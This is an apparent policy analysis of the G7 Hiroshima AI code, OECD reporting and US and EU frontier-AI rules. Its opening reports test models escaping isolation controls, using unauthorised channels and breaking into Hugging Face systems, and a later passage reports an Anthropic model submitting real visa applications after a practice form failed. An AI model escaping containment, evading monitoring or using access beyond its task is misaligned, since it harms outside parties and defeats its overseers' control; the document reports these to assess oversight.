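In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

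This was a limited case of loss of control, and it happened in the setting that OpenAI had described to the OECD. In its April 2025 report, the one on file at the time, OpenAI wrote that "testing occurs in environments which meet high security standards", particularly when its staff evaluate unreleased models or need to avoid "leakage or unintended exposure". It also mentioned access restricted to authorised users, audit logs and monitoring.

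The escape does not clearly contradict that answer, although a reader of it would not have expected a model to escape. OpenAI had written that it secures the environments "according to our internal standards" but did not disclose them. The precautions it named would also do more to stop unauthorised people from getting in than to contain a model. OpenAI did not claim in this answer that its test systems had no route to the internet.

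OpenAI's statement on agents is harder to reconcile with what happened. It wrote that it evaluates advanced agents in real time through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". In July, agents compromised Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion and made it public. OpenAI announced the following week that its models had been responsible. If the monitoring covered these tests, it did not enforce safe behavior. OpenAI could reply that the sentence was about agents used by customers, since it follows a passage on deployed models, but the wording is not limited to them.

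The capability thresholds were no easier to apply. OpenAI told the OECD that a "Critical" model needs sufficient safeguards before any further development. When Fortune (2026) asked whether the models in the attack had met that standard, OpenAI did not answer the question but promised a review and a technical report. Fortune also pointed to room for dispute in the policy itself, which says a critical model must be able to find zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Outsiders therefore could not hold OpenAI to even the most specific promise in its answer on risk.

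OpenAI wrote in its report that it shares information about incidents with a broader impact through public posts. It did so, publishing a first account in July and another on 26 August.

According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its work of monitoring catastrophic risks to other groups. The source is a computer-generated summary of press coverage, so it deserves some caution. OpenAI's 2025 report relied heavily on the Preparedness Framework but did not mention the team, so dissolving the team did not contradict anything OpenAI had filed.

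The OECD's public database of AI incidents had an entry on the attack by 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Such entries do not represent the OECD's official views, and the reporting rules do not require its staff to compare them with what companies have filed.

OpenAI has since filed a second report, for the third quarter of 2026, which the OECD published on 2 October. OpenAI had pledged in May, before the attack, to report under version 2.0, so the filing alone does not show that the OECD demanded an explanation. There is no public sign that the OECD asked OpenAI for a complementary submission or removed it from the HAIP Brand, though the OECD may have asked for information privately.

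Both of OpenAI's reports were still in the register on 30 November 2026. This is weak evidence of the company's standing, because the register also keeps reports from companies such as SoftBank and AI21, which have filed nothing since the spring of 2025. A delisting would affect the HAIP Brand page, which is separate from the register.

OpenAI could have faced removal for late reporting, without any finding about its conduct. The rules require a report every 12 months, but OpenAI published its two reports nearly 18 months apart, and the first was already three months past due for renewal when the attack took place. Microsoft and Salesforce have gaps as long, and the register has no report from any organisation with a publication date between 29 December 2025 and 2 October 2026, the period in which the OECD moved to version 2.0. The OECD seems not to have enforced the deadline for anyone.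 That is understandable during a change of forms, but it meant that the yearly renewal rule, the easiest one to enforce, did not produce an up-to-date account of OpenAI's testing in the year it was most needed.

Version 2.0 would have drawn out more detail about the tests, but perhaps not whether OpenAI's security measures would work, which was the detail that mattered. Its list of security measures includes "Network isolation from external access" and restrictions on outgoing internet traffic. OpenAI had controls that were supposed to isolate its models, so it could probably have ticked both boxes in good faith the day before the attack. The OECD asks which measures a developer uses, and a developer can answer truthfully without knowing whether they would hold against its newest model.

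### Is an unchecked report worth having?

The best argument for unverified reports is that other people can check them. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers can compare their answers on data protection and ask about the differences. A researcher can look for promises that a company has quietly dropped. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to notice an exaggeration. All of them can compare OpenAI's conduct with its account of monitoring agents only because OpenAI published that account.

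Reporting may also improve a company's internal practices. According to an OECD article on participants' experience, the framework encourages companies to reflect, coordinate and disclose in ways they might not have considered before. For example, someone has to ask the security team what it does, and may sometimes learn something unexpected. Several participants felt that companies should be praised, not punished, for publishing even a modest report.

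Verifying the reports would be slow and expensive. To confirm one sentence about secure testing, an inspector would need access to OpenAI's network, enough skill to attack it and permission to see unreleased models. The OECD has no legal power to demand any of this. Companies that volunteered for a few hours of paperwork might not agree to an inspection, and some would probably withdraw, leaving the public without their reports.

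These are good reasons to keep the reports, but readers can use them to compare companies only if the companies answer in comparable ways. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, assessed the framework and found that it limits comparability and leaves its purpose, audience and use uncertain. Anthropic gave a link and OpenAI wrote several paragraphs in answer to the same question, and a customer cannot tell from these answers which company accepts more risk. The boxes in version 2.0 should make answers easier to compare, at least for the measures they list.

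The people who can compare reports are also not always the people at risk. A bank that dislikes a supplier's answers can choose another supplier, but reading OpenAI's report would not have protected Hugging Face, which was attacked by a model that was not for sale, during a test it had no part in. For risks of this kind, the important facts are about what happens inside a company before release, which customers, researchers and rivals cannot see. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's isolation had failed because the models reached another company, which noticed. If the models had stopped at OpenAI's own research systems, its answer about high security standards might still look sound.

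The OECD could do more under its published rules. After a serious incident, it could ask the company for a complementary submission stating which of its answers no longer hold, and publish the reply beside the original report. If the company ignored the request, the OECD could delist it on that ground alone, without having to decide whether the company's tests had been safe enough.

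## What the published reports show

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's register held 60 reports from 44 organisations. Most of these organisations do not develop frontier AI, so the total is a poor guide to how much the public has learned about severe risk. A better guide is which leading developers have filed reports and whether their answers show how much risk they would accept.

### Who has filed

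When the OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025, some companies had already promised to submit reports. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 submitted reports, although Amazon's appeared only on 31 October, more than six months after the first deadline.

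The OECD announced a first batch of 19 reports, and the register lists 19 dated up to 23 April 2025. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, added the 20th in May. Amazon and three others brought the total to 24 by November, and the Indian company Infosys completed the first round of 25 on 29 December.

Pledges to use version 2.0 of the form were more numerous than before but less reliable. The OECD announced in May 2026 that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57. The OECD's published list has 55 names and one blank space. Six months later, only 20 of those 55 had a new report in the register. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November, but many came from organisations not on the list, including Anthropic. The other 35 listed organisations can still file, since the OECD accepts reports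 at any time.

The table follows eight leading developers through both rounds.

| Developer | Named in February 2025 | First report | Named in May 2026 | New report by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 15 April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | 18 April 2025 | Probably | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
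| Amazon | Yes | 31 October 2025 | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | None | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | None | No | No |
| xAI | No | None | No | No |

Google's name is missing from the register, but an unnamed American entry has the same date as Google's 2025 report, so the unnamed American entry of October 2026 is probably Google's as well. If so, four of the eight companies reported in the second round, compared with five in the first. At the end of November, Amazon's first report was only a month past its renewal date, so Amazon may still bring the total back to five.

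Meta and xAI are based in the United States and have been eligible from the start, but neither has filed a report. Their absence leaves a bigger gap than the absence of any number of smaller firms would, because the most permissive developer can account for most of the total danger. The OECD cannot tell from its register whether that developer is among the companies that never filed.

Nine of the 15 organisations that reported for the first time on 2 October 2026 were French, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro. No French organisation had reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so a presiding government can evidently recruit organisations at home. However, Mistral AI, the French company that matters most for frontier risk, had pledged but not filed a report by the end of November. The register has no entry from the United Kingdom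 or Italy, although both belong to the G7.

### What the OECD made of the first reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, an OECD working paper of September 2025, covers 20 organisations and follows the themes of the questionnaire, from identifying risks to safety research. In its announcement of the paper, the OECD (2025) wrote that many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves.

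The OECD also concluded that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. This goes further than the evidence supports, because the OECD doesn't check whether developers' answers are true. The evidence shows only that developers report taking such steps.

The sample is also poorly suited to studying frontier risk. Only four of the 20 organisations (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) were among the eight developers in the table. The rest included telecommunications companies, tiny consultancies and a school. A practice that "many" of these organisations share may therefore not be common among the companies with the most dangerous models. The OECD now says on its website that the paper analysed all 25 first-round reports, but it can't have, because five of them, including Amazon's, were published later.

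Writing in the trade press, Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found wide variance among the reports in the OECD's analysis and attributed it partly to the unstructured questionnaire. He also noted that the companies emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which is striking in answers to a voluntary G7 questionnaire.

### What Brookings found

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings study done with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, is the fullest independent assessment. It draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people, and interviews with civil society representatives, staff at large companies and some of the framework's designers.

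The survey is the weakest part. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the 110 respondents are not a representative sample. About half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. People who answer a survey on AI reporting are probably better informed than most, so awareness among ordinary business customers may well be lower.

Bogen and colleagues' counts from the reports themselves are more reliable. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the others took a mixed or different approach. About a third relied heavily on links, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers instead of writing new ones. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.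 Their annex lists Anthropic's at 10, Amazon's at 23, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60.

Bogen and colleagues also found that even the more detailed answers stayed mostly general and were hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming without giving error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Companies rarely supplied the kind of figure a reader would need to judge a safeguard, such as the one in the earlier example of Alder and Birch, where outside testers got past each company's filter in 2 per cent of attempts.

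The researchers partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something rather than how. They also found that some developers of large general-purpose models gave less detail than smaller firms and sent readers to documents that the developers manage themselves. The researchers saw this as a paradox because such companies face the most public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail.

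Some of the study's recommendations match what the OECD did four months later in version 2.0, such as mixing tick boxes with open questions and providing guidance for organisations in different roles. The researchers also wanted companies to answer in the report itself instead of relying on links, and to state which parts of the report had been externally audited, by whom, when, and with what result. They suggested tying updates to events such as a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities, rather than to a fixed schedule. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to submit a new report to the OECD after its models attacked Hugging Face, even if its old one had not expired.

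One proposal would give companies a stronger reason to take part by having governments and large customers count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts. This would probably bring in more reports, but without audits it would also reward companies for making their safeguards sound better than they are.

Companies may resist efforts to make their reports easier to compare. Bogen and colleagues describe an earlier University of Tokyo study in which researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, mostly Japanese, and met objections to their proposal to score or rank the reports. A ranking would benefit companies with strong practices, but those with weak practices could stop reporting. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework's design, fewer than half had filed a report.

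Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since moved to Amazon Web Services. The study is critical of large developers and shows them no obvious favour. But its recommendations all aim at a better voluntary system, which large developers would probably prefer to a compulsory one.

### Four companies on severe risk

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI answered the same questions and reported within days of one another in April 2025, so their reports are the fairest test of whether readers can compare developers. The table below covers their answers to the first six questions, on how they identify and evaluate risk.

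| Company | Capability threshold | Probability of harm | Rule for stopping | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None stated; link to its website | None | None stated | Link to its website |
| Google | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and deceptive alignment | None | None stated | Independent groups, including an unnamed government body |
| Microsoft | Low to critical risk ratings for three dangerous capabilities | None | Pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Unnamed experts |
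| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" | None, though it rates likelihood | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, without sufficient safeguards | The American and British AI Safety Institutes, METR and Apollo |

Microsoft gave the clearest rule for when to stop work on a model. It tracks whether a model could substantially help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out a highly destructive cyberattack, and whether the model can complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards, while a high or critical rating leads to further review and precautions. If it finds a risk that it cannot "sufficiently mitigate", it promises to pause development and deployment until its methods can address the risk. The G7 did not ask for this promise in its code. Microsoft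 alone decides what is sufficient, and its answer gives no example of a model that failed to meet this standard.

Google's answer addresses timing better. A model can gain new abilities between tests, so a company that waits until a test shows a dangerous ability may act too late. Google therefore sets an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the threshold. One set of its levels concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developers' aims while pursuing others. The G7's list of risks does not mention deception. In these answers, Google did not commit to holding back a model that reached a Critical Capability Level.

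OpenAI disclosed the most about outside testing. It named two independent research groups that had tested its o1 model: METR, which examined how well the model could work on its own and carry out AI research, and Apollo, which looked for scheming, meaning that a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Naming the testers lets sceptical readers look for the testers' own accounts. OpenAI also wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers had tested GPT-4o, an earlier model, with access to versions of it for several months before release. Google said that some groups tested Gemini 1.5 full-time and others for a day or two a week, but did not identify them. Microsoft promised to involve qualified outside experts "as appropriate", which leaves open whether any had tested a particular model.

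Anthropic answered nearly every question in its April 2025 report by linking to the Transparency Hub on its website. It did have thresholds, which are covered in its public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document the report mentions several times. A link may suit a reader who wants the latest information, but anyone who follows it now will read answers that Anthropic wrote after filing the report. For example, the linked page, *Voluntary Commitments*, now describes a framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law that did not exist when Anthropic filed.

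### Can a reader compare the answers or add them up?

A reader can compare the four answers on some points. Microsoft promised to pause, while Google made no such promise in these answers. OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, named its testers. A customer or legislator could reasonably ask the companies about these differences.

The reports do not give enough detail to compare levels of risk between companies. Microsoft and OpenAI both use the ratings "high" and "critical", but OpenAI restricts further development of a model rated critical, while Microsoft requires the same review and safeguards before deployment as for a high rating, and development need only stop if the company cannot reduce the risk enough. The companies may also apply the ratings to different abilities, because neither report explains what a model would have to do in a test to earn them. A model that OpenAI rates high might be rated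 medium at Microsoft, or the other way round.

The answers also can't be added up to work out the total risk to the public, because the companies gave labels (two "highs" and a "Critical Capability Level") rather than probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that three developers had put the yearly chance of their models contributing to an epidemic with a million deaths at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000. If the chances were independent, the combined figure would be about 1 in 590, and a government could decide whether that was too much.

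The companies have a defensible reason for leaving out probabilities. Microsoft warned that the science of evaluation is still young and that many common benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly. OpenAI wrote that some risks "resist easy quantification" and that it relies on expert judgement for them. A figure of 1 in 1,000 based on such tests might be wrong by a factor of 100 yet look authoritative in a government report. A company that published one would also risk lawsuits and bad press.

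OpenAI rates likelihood, so it must have some scale for doing so, even if the levels are only "rare" or "possible". It could have disclosed that scale without claiming more precision than it has. Outsiders would learn more from a rough range and the reasons for it than from knowing only that a scale exists.

The answers show some agreement on which risks to worry about. The three companies that answered in their own words all test for offensive cyber capabilities and for some form of autonomy, such as the ability to spread without help or to do AI research. Microsoft and OpenAI also name biological and chemical weapons in these answers. All three organise their policies on severe risk around capability thresholds. This helps governments that want a common limit, since they would not need to persuade these companies to adopt thresholds, though they would still need to find out where each company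 had set them.

### More reports or better ones?

Critics of version 2.0 can argue that the OECD increased the number of reports by moving away from frontier risk. The eight leading developers supplied five of the 25 reports in the first round. In the second, they supplied four of the 35 that the OECD had published by the end of November, counting Google's. The growth came from companies that mostly use or adapt other companies' models. The report from RATP, a transport operator, describes how the company manages AI, but readers can't use it to judge how likely somebody is to start an epidemic with a frontier model.

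The OECD argues for wide participation partly because it would help AI spread through the economy. Yasushi Masaki, its deputy secretary-general, said in remarks quoted by IT-Online that reporting by a broad range of organisations would help AI adoption "across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". He added that the simpler process would support small and medium-sized firms in particular. Wider adoption is a sensible aim for an economic organisation, but it is a different aim from limiting catastrophic risk.

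Including smaller firms could also improve safety. Much of the everyday harm from AI depends on the organisations that deploy it. A hospital or transport operator, for example, can make a sound model dangerous by using it for the wrong task. Bogen and colleagues found that small developers often answered well on testing but had little to report on governance, so answering the questionnaire might prompt them to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Some of these firms also treated their reports as advertising. A deployer that has answered questions about risk may also start asking its suppliers, including frontier developers, similar questions.

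The OECD now asks frontier developers for more than it did in 2025, with new questions on thresholds, release decisions and agents, so the critics are mostly wrong about the questions themselves. A report from RATP does not reduce how much OpenAI reports.

The critics have a stronger case against the decision to keep one form for everybody, which lets even a frontier developer describe internal processes instead of thresholds. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter framework for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations in the main one. With two forms, the OECD could have required the largest developers to state a threshold while asking a school or a transport company for something simpler. A few companies might have refused to report, perhaps ones whose reports the public most needs.

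Version 2.0 has not yet brought in the missing frontier developers either. A shorter form helps a company with ten employees, but Meta and xAI can easily spare someone for a few hours, so the length of the questionnaire is probably not why they stayed away.

The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analytical review to submit reports by 1 September 2026. The review is the OECD's first opportunity to count how many frontier developers stated a threshold when the form required an answer, and how many described a committee instead.

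## How the code fits American and European rules

When the G7 approved its code of conduct, the United States and the European Union were each preparing mandatory rules for the same companies. The American rules lasted less than 15 months, while the European rules are now in force. Developers therefore apply the same voluntary code alongside very different obligations in the two jurisdictions.

### From Luleå to the G7

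Less than two weeks after the Hiroshima summit, American and European officials announced plans for a voluntary AI code of their own at a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for aligning policy across the Atlantic. The council met in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023). The co-chairs included Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission.

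Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023) reports that Vestager wanted non-binding international standards on risk audits, transparency and other matters. The EU and US would present the finished code to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, and companies could then sign up. The two sides promised a draft within weeks but do not seem to have published one separately. The G7 code followed five months later. It covers transparency in some detail, but its closest provision to a risk audit is a request for independent external testing.

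The EU mainly needed something to cover the years before its AI Act took effect. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, but The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that it would enter into force in 2025 at the earliest. NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that the voluntary standards were meant to bridge that gap.

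The United States had no comparable law on the way. Blinken said the code would be open to "all like-minded countries", and a voluntary text probably appealed to him because it let the United States lead other democracies without waiting for Congress. The two sides agreed less about China, an issue that a code for developers avoided. The South China Morning Post's *US and EU officials developing guidelines for AI and other new tech* reported that their joint statement softened American language on rivalry with China.

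In July 2023, the White House published voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The G7 took much of its code from these commitments. The companies had already promised to test for most of the risks that the G7 later listed. The exception for useful cyber capabilities and the standard for detecting insider threats also come from the American document. The G7 added nuclear risks, models that train other models, threats to democratic values and events that set off a chain reaction of harm. So on frontier risk, the US government was largely approving its own text. Its approval in 2023 is weak evidence that it would accept a limit drafted by someone else.

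President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders issued the code. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The following January, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies would begin doing so. In December 2023, EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, eight days after the G7 ministers endorsed their framework. The United States and the EU therefore both expected to back the voluntary code with binding rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

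### What a Hiroshima report counts for in Europe

The AI Act has one loose link to work such as the G7's. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission's department for general-purpose AI, encourages codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". A European code can therefore borrow from the G7 code, but Article 56 does not allow a company to meet its legal duties by following the G7 code instead.

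The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does help developers comply with the law. It has chapters on copyright, transparency, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes these as models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in Biden's order was ten times higher. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, the experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter call the code a voluntary tool for meeting binding obligations. A developer may choose another method but must then show that it is adequate.

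The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A Hiroshima report has no formal value in EU compliance. The OECD warns on its register that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company could hand its report to the AI Office as supporting evidence, but the report would leave out most of what the office needs. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that signatories of the EU code must send the office a report on each model, including their analysis of its systemic risks, before they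 place the model on the market. OpenAI's April 2025 Hiroshima report, for example, could not have contained test results for a model the company finished that autumn.

Preparing for EU rules makes a Hiroshima report easier to write, since staff can reuse their descriptions of tests, security and governance. This may be one reason why, as Hersey noticed, companies put such emphasis on EU legislation in their reports. The influence seems to run mostly from EU rules to the OECD's questionnaire.

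EU law also applies to Meta and xAI, which have not taken part in the voluntary reporting, when they offer general-purpose models in the EU. In 2025, xAI signed the EU code's safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code but is still bound by the law.

### What is left of the code in Washington

The main federal text on frontier AI is now Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the G7, the OECD or the code of conduct. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did not mention them either when it announced new testing agreements with developers in May 2026. It attributed the agreements' terms to directives from the commerce secretary and to Trump's AI Action Plan.

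A third document that could in principle draw on the code is the voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which the June order required officials to design. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the text, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

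Another federal document may cite the code, but neither the order nor the announced testing agreements depend on it. This is only weak evidence that the administration has turned against the code, because a president has little reason to mention a G7 text in an order on domestic cybersecurity. But it means the administration could abandon the code without changing its main rules on frontier AI.

The order is also narrower than the code. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the focus appears to have shifted from AI safety under Biden's order, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting against cyberattacks. The June order deals mainly with one of the seven risks that the G7 listed for testing.

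American courts might still give the code some weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed them. The firm was writing about the White House accord of September 2026, but a lawyer could make the same argument about the Hiroshima code.

### Four points of comparison

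The table compares the G7 code with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, including its Code of Practice, and with what the US government does in practice.

| | G7 code of conduct | EU rules | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers should test at several checkpoints | Compulsory, with a report to the AI Office | Voluntary government access to models |
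| Outside evaluation | Independent testers, on terms the developer chooses | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Government evaluators, who now publish little |
| Incident reporting | Encouraged, without a definition or deadline | Compulsory for serious incidents, with deadlines | Officials demand immediate disclosure but have published no binding rule |
| Who decides that a risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer, using criteria set in advance | The developer, unless the government steps in |

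The EU's requirements for testing before release are the most demanding on paper. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with a simpler method. A company therefore can't rely on an outdated test just because it is cheap.

American testing is voluntary, but the testers sometimes get unusually good access. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and it says developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these versions to find out what a thief could do with the model after disabling its filters. The G7 code does not call for such versions. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts five participating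 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, and describes them as every major American frontier lab.

The June order added a separate arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

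**Outside evaluation.** The G7 code, the EU code and American rules all have a place for evaluators from outside the company, but they differ on who those evaluators are. The EU code requires a developer to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless its model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The G7 code does not require evaluators to have any particular skill. In the United States, the outside evaluator is usually the government.

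A government evaluator can work with classified information, which a private laboratory usually can't, but the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

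For cyber capabilities, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on AI developers for money, assess the standards. Private auditors may also become more common because the companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

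**Incident reporting.** Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Its task was to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one online. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The department said it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems.

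Under the G7 code, Anthropic would have had no deadline for reporting this. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU code sets limits for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for certain other serious harms. Twenty unprocessed forms would probably not qualify as a serious incident. The EU's rules may also miss some more dangerous events. They apply to models placed on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether they covered the internal OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

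Washington reacted more strongly to the visa applications than the EU's rules would have required. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) called this a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, but its legal basis is much less clear. The task force was still considering mandatory requirements on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). It had not discussed any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, as Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, citing Bloomberg. The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

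The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. If they lead to a compulsory system, the United States could require reports of near misses that the EU does not cover. For now, a company that ignored the demand would risk angering the administration, but it is hard to identify a rule it would have broken.

The EU has no common limit on acceptable risk to bring to a negotiation, because its Code of Practice lets each developer set its own. Under Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify their own criteria for accepting systemic risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. The criteria must be measurable and fixed in advance, which stops a company from relaxing them just before a launch, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that risk tolerance may still vary. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, have identical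 models that help a beginner to plan six of the ten stages in making a pathogen. If Alder had set its limit at seven stages and Birch at five, Alder could release its model and Birch could not, and both would have followed the EU code. The Commission could presumably challenge a limit of ten, but it has not told developers where between five and seven the limit should be.

The American threshold instead identifies models that the government may ask to examine. The NSA designates these as "covered frontier models", but the designation does not mean they are too dangerous to release. The June order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. The order would not stop a developer from releasing its model even if officials examined it for 30 days and said they were alarmed.

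The government can nevertheless act outside that process. Within two weeks of signing the order, Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The Congressional Research Service, probably referring to the same episode, says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration had evidently found some risk unacceptable, but other companies could not tell from this what level of risk would lead to a similar order. Because the restriction targeted foreign nationals, it also offers little guidance on how much risk Americans and Europeans should accept together.

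### Real agreement and shared vocabulary

The G7 code, the EU rules and the American evaluators overlap most in what to test before release. All three cover cyberattacks and assistance with biological or chemical weapons. A developer that does the testing the EU requires will have met most of the G7 code's provisions on these risks, though the reverse is not true. The G7's digital ministers are considering common test methods, according to Jiji Press, and these would therefore suit both sides. The AI Office and CAISI could run the same biology test on the same model and compare the scores without first agreeing on a pass mark. This would be harder for cyber capabilities, because the American benchmark is classified.

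American and European approaches to outside evaluation partly overlap. Both governments accept that developers should not be the only ones to test their models, but a European regulator can't give much weight to an American evaluation it is not allowed to read. Sharing results in confidence would help, and the two governments could do that without changing the G7 code.

The G7 code, the EU and the White House all favour incident reporting in principle, but they have no common definition of an incident. The visa applications prompted a public demand from a White House task force, yet they would probably not have required a report in Europe. Adding a shared definition and reporting deadline would be a modest change to the code, and neither government's existing rules clearly prohibit it.

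The overlap between American and European rules on acceptable risk is almost entirely a matter of wording. If the G7 adopted a sentence requiring developers to withhold any model with an unacceptable risk, neither the EU nor the United States would have to change its rules. Each developer in Europe would apply the limit it had already chosen, and developers in the United States would also decide for themselves unless the president disagreed.

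## What the United States has backed and refused since January 2025

The Trump administration has approved at least four G7 texts that deal with AI, and in three of them the members wrote favourably about the Hiroshima AI Process. The administration has also refused to sign an international statement in Paris, criticised "codes of conduct" and agreed its own voluntary scheme with American companies.

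American support for the process could mean three things, and one can easily exist without the others. US approval of the 2023 texts stands until an administration withdraws it. American companies take part as long as they file reports with the OECD. The US government puts effort into the process only if its officials spend time or money on it, for example by proposing a better version of the code. A government can leave its name on an old text without doing anything further, and a company may report because a customer in Tokyo wants to see its answers.

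### The refusal in Paris

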